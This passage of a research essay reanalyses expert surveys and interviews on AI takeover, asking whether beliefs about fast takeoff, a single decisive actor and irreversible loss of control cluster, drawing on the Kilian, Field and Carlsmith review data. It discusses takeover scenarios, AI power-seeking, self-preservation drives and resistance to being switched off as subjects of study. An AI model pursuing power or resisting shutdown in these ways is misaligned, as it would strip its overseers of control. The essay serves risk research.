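| **No sudden jump** | Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | "What failure looks like" parts 1 and 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web |

"Brain-in-a-box" is the survey's "Superintelligence" scenario under another name. In researcher Andrew Critch's "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent over a few months, slowly enough for capabilities to spread between them, and eventually divide up the Earth and the space above it. In Daniel Kokotajlo's soft-takeoff story, one AI buys more computing hardware, invests in improving itself and pulls ahead without a sudden jump until it can defeat all opposition.

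The survey had no named option for either of the grid's mixed combinations. "Superintelligence" is in the top left corner and both parts of "What failure looks like" are in the bottom right, while war and misuse are not AI takeovers and so are not on the grid. Someone who expected "Flash economy" or Kokotajlo's story had to use "other" or choose a named scenario that didn't quite fit. Clarke and Martin found that at least a few respondents had described variations on the named takeover scenarios under "other". The people who held one belief without another, who are the most useful for measuring clustering, were therefore the hardest to find in the results.

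The grid shows how seven scenarios combine these features, but it doesn't measure how people's beliefs cluster. One of the two scenarios with a sudden jump has a single winner, compared with one of the five without a jump. Using the formula for yes-or-no answers, the correlation between speed and a single winner is 0.3. But each scenario counts once, however many people find it convincing. Writers also have a reason to publish scenarios that are missing from the literature, so the mixed groups may be better represented among the scenarios than among people's beliefs.

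The labels also depend on how speed is defined. Clarke and Martin looked for a sudden jump, but a takeoff can be fast, taking between days and about two years, without one. AI progress in Kokotajlo's story is much faster than today's, and in some versions the transition to far superhuman AI could take less than two years. His scenario would then move up a row, and no scenario would combine a slow takeoff with a single winner.

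### The unpublished results

In June 2021, Clarke and colleagues released only a short version of their results and said they might publish the rest later. That summer, Astral Codex Ten wrote about the full paper and said it was not yet public. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) still described the survey in the words of the short version. There is no sign that a full version ever came out.

A proper write-up would help with some of these problems. It could give the correlations alongside the number of people each one is based on, and show how answers about "Superintelligence" varied with estimates of the overall risk. But the researchers had promised participants that nobody else would see the raw responses, so outsiders could not have reanalysed them person by person. Even a reanalysis could not separate Ana from Ben, because that takes separate questions about speed and the number of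 actors, which some later surveys did ask.

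## Has any survey asked about speed and the number of actors separately?

In 2022, three researchers asked AI experts to rate the likelihood of a fast takeoff and, separately, the likelihood that only one laboratory or government programme would have advanced AI. They did not ask about an unstoppable strike. Because the same people rated both items, the answers could show whether those who think one is likely tend to think the other is too. The published analysis doesn't show this, mainly because it averages everyone's ratings before combining any two items.

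### What the experts rated

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey ran a survey to help build scenarios about AI and international security, reported in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022; published in *Futures* in 2023). They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, diffusion (how widely advanced AI spreads), race dynamics and international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, 47 in all by their count. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security if it happened.

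Kilian and colleagues collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings. They suspected that fewer people rated impact because it required more speculation. They approached university groups that study AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, existential risk organisations and published machine-learning researchers. They also recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences, so the sample probably mixed risk specialists like those Clarke and colleagues surveyed with ordinary machine-learning researchers and some enthusiasts. The survey ended with two questions about expertise, but the published ratings are averages across all respondents. The researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias.

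These are the conditions for speed and diffusion, with the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Definition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | "radical shift in power from AGI to artificial superintelligence", in minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | Rapid but without a sharp jump, over months or years, faster than society expects | 0.55 | 0.60 |
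| Moderate, competitive | Similar speed, but "actively pursued, for competitive advantage" | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Slow takeoff | Incremental, over decades or longer | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Centralised | "discovered by and confined to one lab or government program" | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Multipolar | Leading companies in several countries, "with technological parity" | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Decentralised | "widely available through open-source networks" | 0.49 | 0.40 |

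The fast takeoff condition is so extreme that someone who expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a year would have to rate a moderate condition highly instead, along with people who expect it to take eight years. The wording also varied. *AI Alternative Futures*, a spreadsheet version of the survey, gives the time for a fast takeoff as "hours/days/months". *Definitions for Conditions*, the reference sheet for respondents, defines the other three speeds but not the fast one, and lists the "standard hard takeoff" under a different dimension, capability.

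The centralised condition describes who develops advanced AI, which only partly determines whether a single actor becomes decisive. One company could be the only one with such a system for a year, then lose its lead to rivals or its independence to a government. The moderate competitive condition assumes competitors exist, so a rating of speed is partly a rating of the number of actors.

No condition describes an unstoppable strike. The closest is probably power-seeking, which respondents rated 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact. In that condition, AI systems acquire resources, this is hard to detect and the potential to lose control is high. The definition doesn't cover whether people could regain control. The condition on monopolies includes companies that, in the extreme, are beyond the reach of governments, but several companies could be in that position at once.

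### How confident were they in a world of many systems?

Kilian and colleagues conclude that experts were confident in futures with many interacting AI systems and more uncertain about a single powerful agent. Among the diffusion conditions, experts rated the multipolar one highest by a wide margin and centralised diffusion lowest. Among the capability conditions, they gave the highest rating (0.66) to an "AI ecology", in which many AI systems and agents develop together. Fast takeoff scored lower than the researchers expected.

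Respondents' preference for many actors over one is clear, but it is less clear that they doubted fast takeoff, because they rated it well above slow takeoff. Kilian and colleagues also describe a decline in the belief that one institution will control advanced AI, but they had no earlier round of the same questions to compare with.

The ratings aren't ordinary probabilities either. Respondents chose from five bands, from 0–10% to 91–100%, and were instructed to judge plausibility rather than make predictions. Their answers within a dimension didn't have to add up to 100%. The average ratings add up to 1.88 for the four speeds and 1.53 for the three diffusion conditions. Scaling each set to total 1 gives 24% for fast takeoff, 25% for centralised diffusion and 43% for multipolar diffusion. This is crude, since the conditions overlap, but it makes more sense than reading the 0.45 for fast takeoff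 as a nearly even chance of a takeoff within days. The 24% is also closer to the median of 10% that Grace and colleagues found for a much less demanding timetable of two years.

### How the method combines ratings

Kilian and colleagues used *general morphological analysis*, a method that the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed for problems with many dimensions that are hard to quantify. Usually a small group of experts lists the dimensions of a problem and the conditions each could take, goes through the conditions two at a time, and crosses out the pairs that can't occur together. Scenarios are built from whatever survives. Kilian and colleagues replaced the small group's judgements with survey ratings, and their version goes as follows:

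1. **Average the ratings.** Each condition gets one number for likelihood and one for impact.
2. **Pair the conditions.** Each pair gets the average of its two conditions' numbers. Human-level AI has a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.74, and a competitive takeoff has 0.55 and 0.50. The pair therefore gets a likelihood of 0.53 and an impact of 0.62.
3. **Remove inconsistent pairs.** This left 1,120 pairs.
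4. **Group the pairs.** An algorithm called k-means sorts them into a chosen number of clusters.
5. **Write the scenarios.** The researchers match conditions to clusters and describe a future for each.

The second step discards the information that would show whether beliefs cluster. Suppose that four respondents rate two conditions, fast takeoff and a single dominant system, and consider two sets of answers they might give:

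| Respondent | Fast takeoff | Single system, first case | Single system, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

In the first case, the same people expect a fast takeoff and a single dominant system, and the correlation is 1. In the second case, nobody expects both, and the correlation is −1. The pair's likelihood is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 both times. Averaging each person's two answers before averaging across people would also give 0.5.

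A pair's score also isn't the probability that both things happen. The pair of human-level AI and a competitive takeoff scores 0.53, but the chance of both happening can't be higher than 0.51, the chance of the less likely one.

Averaging also rules out any link between the conditions themselves. Here are the scores the method gives to four combinations of speed and diffusion:

| | Centralised | Multipolar | Difference |
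|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | 0.415 | 0.555 | 0.14 |
| **Slow takeoff** | 0.355 | 0.495 | 0.14 |

A multipolar world is rated higher than a centralised one by exactly the same amount whether takeoff is fast or slow. The gap would be the same even if every respondent were sure that a fast takeoff would produce a single winner, because nobody rated one condition on the assumption that another was true.

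Removing inconsistent pairs could have introduced some judgement about which conditions fit together, but probably not much. The study's appendix defines 49 conditions in 15 groups, slightly more than the main text counts. These can form 1,176 pairs, 57 of which join two conditions from the same group, such as fast and slow takeoff. Removing only those 57 would leave 1,119, one fewer than Kilian and colleagues used. So they seem to have kept nearly every combination of conditions from different groups, including fast takeoff with a decentralised world.

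### What the clusters are clusters of

K-means groups condition pairs with similar scores, and its clusters don't show which people hold which beliefs. Each of the 1,120 pairs is a point on a graph, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

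Kilian and colleagues ended up with four clusters and turned each into a scenario:

- **Balancing Act** has a slow takeoff and decentralised AI, with advanced systems more than 40 years away.
- **Accelerating Change** has a moderate, competitive takeoff among several powerful companies and blocs of nations.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks** has many modest AI agents spread across networks, which become capable together.
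- **Emergence** has a fast takeoff in a secretive, centralised programme outside the West, during an arms race and within 20 years.

Emergence is close to Bostrom's story, but the scores suggest that it combines a fast takeoff with a single powerful project mainly because both have a high impact, rather than because experts think they belong together. Fast takeoff with centralised AI scores 0.415 for likelihood and 0.815 for impact. Slow takeoff with decentralised AI, which belongs to Balancing Act, has almost the same likelihood (0.41) but a much lower impact (0.30). The two pairs are far apart on the graph because respondents thought the first would be far more disruptive.

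### What the correlations measure

The study also reports some very high correlations between whole dimensions. The correlation is 0.994 between the type of risk that dominates and the technical safety risk, and 0.993 between race dynamics and the kind of developer. Kilian and colleagues calculated the figure for each dimension by averaging the ratings of all its conditions.

That averaging hides which speeds and which kinds of diffusion each respondent thinks likely, so it can't show how beliefs about speed and control are related. A respondent who rates centralised AI at 0.9 and the other two diffusion conditions at 0.1 has the same diffusion average, 0.37, as one who rates decentralised AI at 0.9 and the others at 0.1, even though they hold opposite views. A correlation between the speed and diffusion averages would at most show that people who rate every speed as likely also tend to rate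 every kind of diffusion as likely.

Kilian and colleagues don't say whether each data point in their correlations is one person. A correlation of 0.99 would be remarkable across individuals guessing about the future on a five-step scale. In one scatterplot of the timeline, speed and diffusion conditions, they averaged the answers in bins of 10. If the correlations use similar bins, the 79 sets of likelihood ratings become about eight data points and the 42 sets of impact ratings become about four. With so few points, very high correlations can easily arise by chance.

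They also calculated correlations between individual conditions, which comes closer to measuring clustering. Fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with advanced AI being more than 40 years away. They then treated the conditions as a network and used an algorithm that found two groups of closely connected conditions. One included fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, human-level AI, influence-seeking systems and advanced AI within 20 years. The other included multipolar and decentralised diffusion, international cooperation and advanced AI more than 40 years away.

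That is the study's best evidence that beliefs about speed and the number of actors go together, but the network uses the impact ratings as well as the likelihood ratings. Kilian and colleagues give both ratings for nine of the conditions in the two groups:

| Group | Conditions with published ratings | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and centralised | 6 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.65 |
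| Slower and more distributed | 3 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.66 |

The two groups do not overlap on impact but overlap almost entirely on likelihood. Respondents may have largely agreed that fast takeoff and centralised AI would both be dangerous but disagreed about whether either would happen.

The individual answers could show whether the two beliefs are related. In the spreadsheet version, each respondent rated the likelihood of a concentrated system and, separately, of a fast takeoff, so someone with all 79 sets of likelihood ratings could calculate the correlation. If the beliefs were unrelated, the correlation would usually fall between about −0.22 and 0.22 by chance, so 79 people are enough to detect a moderate correlation but not a weak one.

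### Later surveys

None of the later surveys that come closest asks the same people separately about speed, a single actor and an unstoppable strike.

In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published the results of a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the experts' predictions of how AI capabilities and governance would affect the global order by 2035. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, describes four worlds that differ in whether capability is concentrated or diffused and whether governance is coherent or fragmented. Takeoff speed isn't one of the two axes. Concentrated capability doesn't have to mean a single winner, since one such world is called "Regulated Bipolarity".

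The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of experts. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth wave asked about AI's effect on AI research and about the valuations and hiring of technology companies. Comparing each person's answers could show whether those who expect faster research also expect a few companies to become much more valuable, though a high valuation is not the same as control.

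*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 researchers that covered both speed and secrecy. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep such systems to themselves. From these totals, between 12 and 17 researchers must have given both answers. About 14 would have done so if the answers were unrelated, so the totals are compatible with a positive link, a negative link or none.

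*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a correlation across individuals, but its reported results include nothing on takeoff speed or on whether anyone could resist a takeover. Among the 59 respondents, all attendees of a summit on existential risk, those who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The correlation between the expected year and the risk was −0.25, though with so few respondents the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, but someone can want that because the problem is neglected, without thinking such a takeover likely.

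Commenters on the survey objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared much of their outlook. One commenter, titotal, pointed out that people who think advanced AI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. A sample that leaves out most people who doubt the AI takeover scenario has less variation in beliefs, so a link that is strong among AI researchers in general could look weak among the people at such a summit.

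## Do AI experts divide into two camps?

In early 2025, Severin Field reported that AI experts see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they cannot. His result doesn't show whether beliefs about a fast takeoff, a single winner and an unstoppable strike go together, because he grouped statements rather than people, and none of the statements was about takeoff speed or the number of actors. He and two colleagues later interviewed 25 researchers about an intelligence explosion. Six raised concentrated power as a concern, but the paper doesn't report whether those six also expected explosive growth.

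### The survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain why experts' estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, range from almost zero to 99%. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

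Field took his statements from interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, conducted with AI experts in 2022. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, then rewrote the nine most common as statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Field's label | Agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
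|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | None | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| 2. Some AIs may deserve moral concern | None | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | None | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
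| 7. Self-preservation drives will emerge | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 8. Safety work often wastes time | None | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

None of these is about takeoff speed. Statement 1 is about when AGI will arrive, and a separate question is about whether people want it built as fast as possible, soon, eventually or never. No item covers how many actors will have advanced AI. Statement 6 comes closest to the unstoppable strike, but people can reject the statement without expecting such a strike. They might think companies would refuse to switch off a profitable system, or that too much of the economy would depend on it.

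### How he arrived at two outlooks

Field drew a network linking two items if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He picked out the five statements with the strongest correlations, labelled three of them "tool" beliefs and two "agent" beliefs, and described the kind of person who holds each set. No algorithm assigned respondents to groups, and he doesn't say how many people belong to either.

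*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, nevertheless credits him with identifying "two polarized camps". If experts were polarised, most would hold one whole set of beliefs and few would be in between. Field's percentages suggest otherwise. In his survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Assuming that the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both, and so held an "agent" belief and a "tool" belief at once.

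The spread of the answers doesn't show whether there are two camps either. Answers to Statement 4 average 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Half the sample answering 2 and half answering 4 would give nearly those figures, but so would a single peak in the middle, with 40% answering 3, 20% each answering 2 and 4, and 10% each answering 1 and 5.

Field gives correlations for 15 of the 36 pairs of statements, and the strongest are 0.33. If half of a group accepts each of two statements, a correlation of 0.33 means that about 67% of those who accept one also accept the other, compared with 33% of those who don't. None of the 15 correlations is between two of the five labelled statements, and those correlations may be stronger.

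Including the safety researchers also raises the correlations. Only seven of them rated the statements, judging by their averages, which are all multiples of one seventh, and the significance levels suggest that about 82 people did so in total. The seven averaged 1.6 to 1.7 points lower than everyone else on statements 5 and 6. That gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14 between the two statements, even if the answers were unrelated within each group. Field needed a few safety researchers to compare professions, but adding a small group with distinctive views to a general sample makes those views look connected.

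### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked how well people knew various technical concepts, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

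He concludes that the least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. Here are the correlations for three concepts, one of which, *scalable oversight*, means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans:

| Familiarity with | "Risks are overstated" | "We can turn AIs off" | "Researchers should be concerned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
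| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

People who knew the last two concepts were somewhat less likely to accept the two reassuring statements. But familiarity hardly correlates with agreeing that researchers should be concerned, which is surely the survey's most direct measure of concern. Field calls the link strong, though even the correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance. He also marks some correlations of around −0.1 as statistically significant, while an appendix reports one of −0.14 as not significant. With about 82 respondents, correlations this small are not significant.

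Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But that 15% is only three or four people, and the safety researchers probably make up a good part of the group that knew the topic.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but worrying about AI could equally lead people to read about it. In a small experiment, he randomly gave respondents either one of three texts about the dangers of advanced technology or an ordinary news article on AI, and their opinions barely changed. He takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

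### One attitude can link many beliefs

Even a survey that did find two camps would leave open why their members agreed. Imagine 1,000 experts, half of them broadly worried about AI and half broadly relaxed. They read five statements, all worded so that agreement expresses worry. Each worried person accepts each statement with a probability of 75%, and each relaxed person with a probability of 25%. Nothing else links the answers. The share accepting any two statements is then

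0.5 × 0.75² + 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.3125

and the correlation is (0.3125 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.25. Every pair would just qualify for a line in Field's network. Yet only 24% of people (0.75 to the fifth power) would give all five of the answers typical of their half. The other 76% would hold a mixture.

Suppose people also respond in the same way to two more statements, one predicting a fast takeoff and the other a single decisive actor. Their answers to these would also correlate at 0.25, although nobody in the group thinks that a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. The beliefs would cluster, but persuading someone that takeoff will be slow wouldn't change their view of who ends up in control. The same correlations could appear without two distinct halves, if worry varied smoothly from person to person.

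Some evidence suggests that general attitudes influence experts' answers. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports on a psychology study in which both AI experts and ordinary people rated beneficial applications as less risky and risky ones as less beneficial. Psychologists call judging risks and benefits by general feeling the *affect heuristic*. Someone who likes AI might therefore agree that its risks are overstated, that safety work wastes time and that misbehaving systems are easy to turn off, without having inferred any of these beliefs from the others.

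However, such an attitude may affect judgements of value more than predictions. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a survey of the German public in which the perceived likelihood of a scenario had little or no correlation with how risky or beneficial people thought it was. Beliefs about takeoff speed and the number of actors are judgements of likelihood. If experts resemble the German public in this respect, which nobody seems to have checked, a general attitude would link these two beliefs less tightly than it links opinions about whether AI is dangerous.

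A survey can separate the two explanations by measuring general attitude as well and calculating a *partial correlation*, which is the correlation left between two beliefs after removing what each shares with the attitude:

partial r = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √[(1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²)]

Here A and B are the two beliefs and G is the attitude. In the imaginary group, the beliefs correlate at 0.25 with each other and at 0.5 with being worried, so the partial correlation is (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0. If the beliefs had correlated at 0.4 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.2, which would suggest some link between them beyond worry.

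Even this calculation can mislead, because worry may result from the beliefs. Someone who comes to expect a fast takeoff and a single winner has good reason to become worried. Adjusting for worry would then remove part of the link the survey was meant to find.

### Two larger surveys of researchers

A single scale from relaxed to worried doesn't fit AI researchers very well. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers that 4,260 of them gave in June and July 2024. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's scheme, wanting AGI soon goes with the "tool" outlook and worrying about catastrophe with the "agent" outlook,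 but in this survey both were more common among researchers who think AGI is inevitable.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard of 2,352 AI scientists, which did sort people statistically. The method, *latent profile analysis*, looks for groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers, in this case about AI's risks and benefits to society. It produced five groups:

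- 40.9% were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits.
- 28.8% were ambiguous.
- 20.6% were positive.
- 9.5% were sceptical.
- 0.2% were indifferent.

The largest group rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high, which few people would do if their answers depended only on whether they liked AI. The questions were about social impacts rather than takeovers, so the result counts against two camps in general opinion but is little evidence about the three beliefs.

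### What the interviews add

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the 2026 interview study by Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, comes much closer to covering the three beliefs. The interviewers spoke with each researcher for 40 to 60 minutes and asked directly about an intelligence explosion and whether companies would release AI systems that can do AI research, but they didn't ask whether a single actor would win.

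Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Those at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and mostly saw a clear path to it. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student said anyone raising the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees suggested the divide arose because believers leave universities for the companies, because company staff have watched progress beat expectations, and because companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

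All three explanations would make beliefs cluster by workplace. Someone who moves to a frontier company may pick up the views common there on speed, secrecy and competition together.

The figure of 17 out of 25 interviewees who expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for their own use is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that companies would sell weaker versions. If only those ten count, between 5 and 10 people both expected internal use and ranked automated AI research among the most urgent risks, rather than between 12 and 17.

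Secrecy also doesn't imply a single winner, since five companies could each hide a powerful model from the public and remain level with one another. The worry about concentrated power is more relevant, but it came up in only six interviews, although the abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. Eighteen interviewees worried that automated research would amplify other risks, and 17 that institutions would not keep up.

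*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later article on the interviews, reports that six of the 25 interviewees expected a winner-take-all outcome. They thought that whoever first automates AI research could speed up its own progress so much that nobody else could catch up. This is decent evidence that some researchers link two of the three beliefs, speed and a single winner, in their own reasoning. The interviewers didn't put the question to everyone, so six is a minimum, and we know little about whether the other 19 would reject the idea.

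Comparing these six with the people who doubted explosive growth would test whether the beliefs cluster. Field found scepticism about explosive growth in 16 interviews and not in the other nine. The six could all be among the nine, or all among the 16. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect about four of the six to be sceptics, and the chance that none of them would be is about 1 in 2,000, so even this small sample could have shown a strong link.

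The paper doesn't make the comparison. It counts each theme separately, and its charts identify people only by type of employer, so readers can't follow one person from chart to chart. The numbered quotations don't allow the comparison either. Participant 8, a former frontier-company researcher, worried about the first company to automate research gaining permanent control. Participant 6, who works at a frontier company, expected gradual change, but the quotations don't include that person's view on concentrated power. Participant 24, a forecaster, said that companies keeping their very advanced systems for internal use only would be a sign of a fast takeoff. This connects secrecy with speed, but it is one person's remark.

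Field's 2026 article also divides the interviewees differently from his survey, along "two independent dimensions". One separates believers from sceptics about AI improving itself beyond human level, and the other separates optimists from pessimists about the result, so a believer can be an optimist. Field doesn't count how many interviewees hold each of the four possible positions, so "independent" is his impression from the conversations. But his division fits the larger surveys better than two camps would.

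### How recruitment and coding affect the results

The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and *snowball sampling*, in which participants recommend others. People tend to recommend others in their social circle, which can make a group look more united than the field is. The interviewers asked for people who might disagree, which can have the opposite effect and may have brought in unusually firm opponents. Either way, the shares of believers and sceptics do not show how common these views are among AI researchers. Recruitment is even more likely to create a divide when organisers choose people for their opposing views of AI risk, as one forecasting project did.

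Field identified the recurring themes himself, including the six mentions of concentrated power, and nobody checked his judgements independently. For the charts, Claude classified each person's position on questions such as whether companies would keep models internal. It received one anonymised transcript at a time and could record that a person had no clear position. The paper reports no comparison of Claude's classifications with those of human coders.

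Random coding mistakes, like random error in survey answers, would weaken any correlation between beliefs, but a bias towards consistency could create one. If someone sounds alarmed throughout an interview, a human or AI coder may read an ambiguous remark about company secrecy as a firm prediction, and an ambiguous remark about speed as belief in an intelligence explosion. Anyone cross-tabulating the existing codes would therefore need a second person to code each answer about speed or control without seeing the rest of the transcript.

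## Do the reviewers of Carlsmith's report accept or reject its premises together?

The reviewers accept or reject the premises together only partly. Ten reviewers gave probabilities for the first five premises of Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Those who expected AI systems to be hard to align also tended to think that humanity would permanently lose control, with a correlation of about 0.81. Most other pairs of premises are weakly correlated or uncorrelated, and all these figures are rough because they come from only ten people. No premise is about a fast takeoff, a single decisive actor or an unstoppable strike, so the evidence on those beliefs comes mostly from the reviewers' written comments.

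### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a six-premise argument about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand fairly accurately what they would gain by holding power over people. Each premise is about events by 2070 and assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

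| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
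| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum.

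The disempowerment premise comes closest to the three beliefs, because people can't reverse a permanent loss of power. But the words "in aggregate" allow many AI systems to cause that loss together, and the premise doesn't require it to happen quickly. Someone who expects hundreds of rival systems to exclude people from every important decision over thirty years could give the premise 95%.

Carlsmith meant to leave open whether an AI takeover would involve a single dominant system. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, objected that arguments for a takeover usually presuppose one. Carlsmith replied in the text of Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that no single person has taken over the world, and people and institutions hold one another in check, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a whole.

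### Twelve reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked people from various backgrounds to review the draft. Twelve reviews are public, and an academic economist declined to publish a thirteenth. These are the probabilities from the public summary table, in per cent, leaving out the Catastrophe column:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Overall |
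|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | 2 |
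| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 2 |
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | below 0.001 |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, and Anonymous 2 gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty. That leaves ten reviewers with figures for all five premises.

Neither Carlsmith nor Open Philanthropy published correlations with the table, so the following are new calculations from its figures.

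| Pair of premises | Correlation, ten reviewers | 95% interval | Without Thorstad | Without Anonymous 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment | 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Timelines and Alignment Difficulty | 0.52 | −0.16 to 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Incentives and Disempowerment | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.84 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment | 0.33 | −0.38 to 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
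| Timelines and Disempowerment | 0.27 | −0.43 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The intervals use a standard method for correlations in small samples. It first converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

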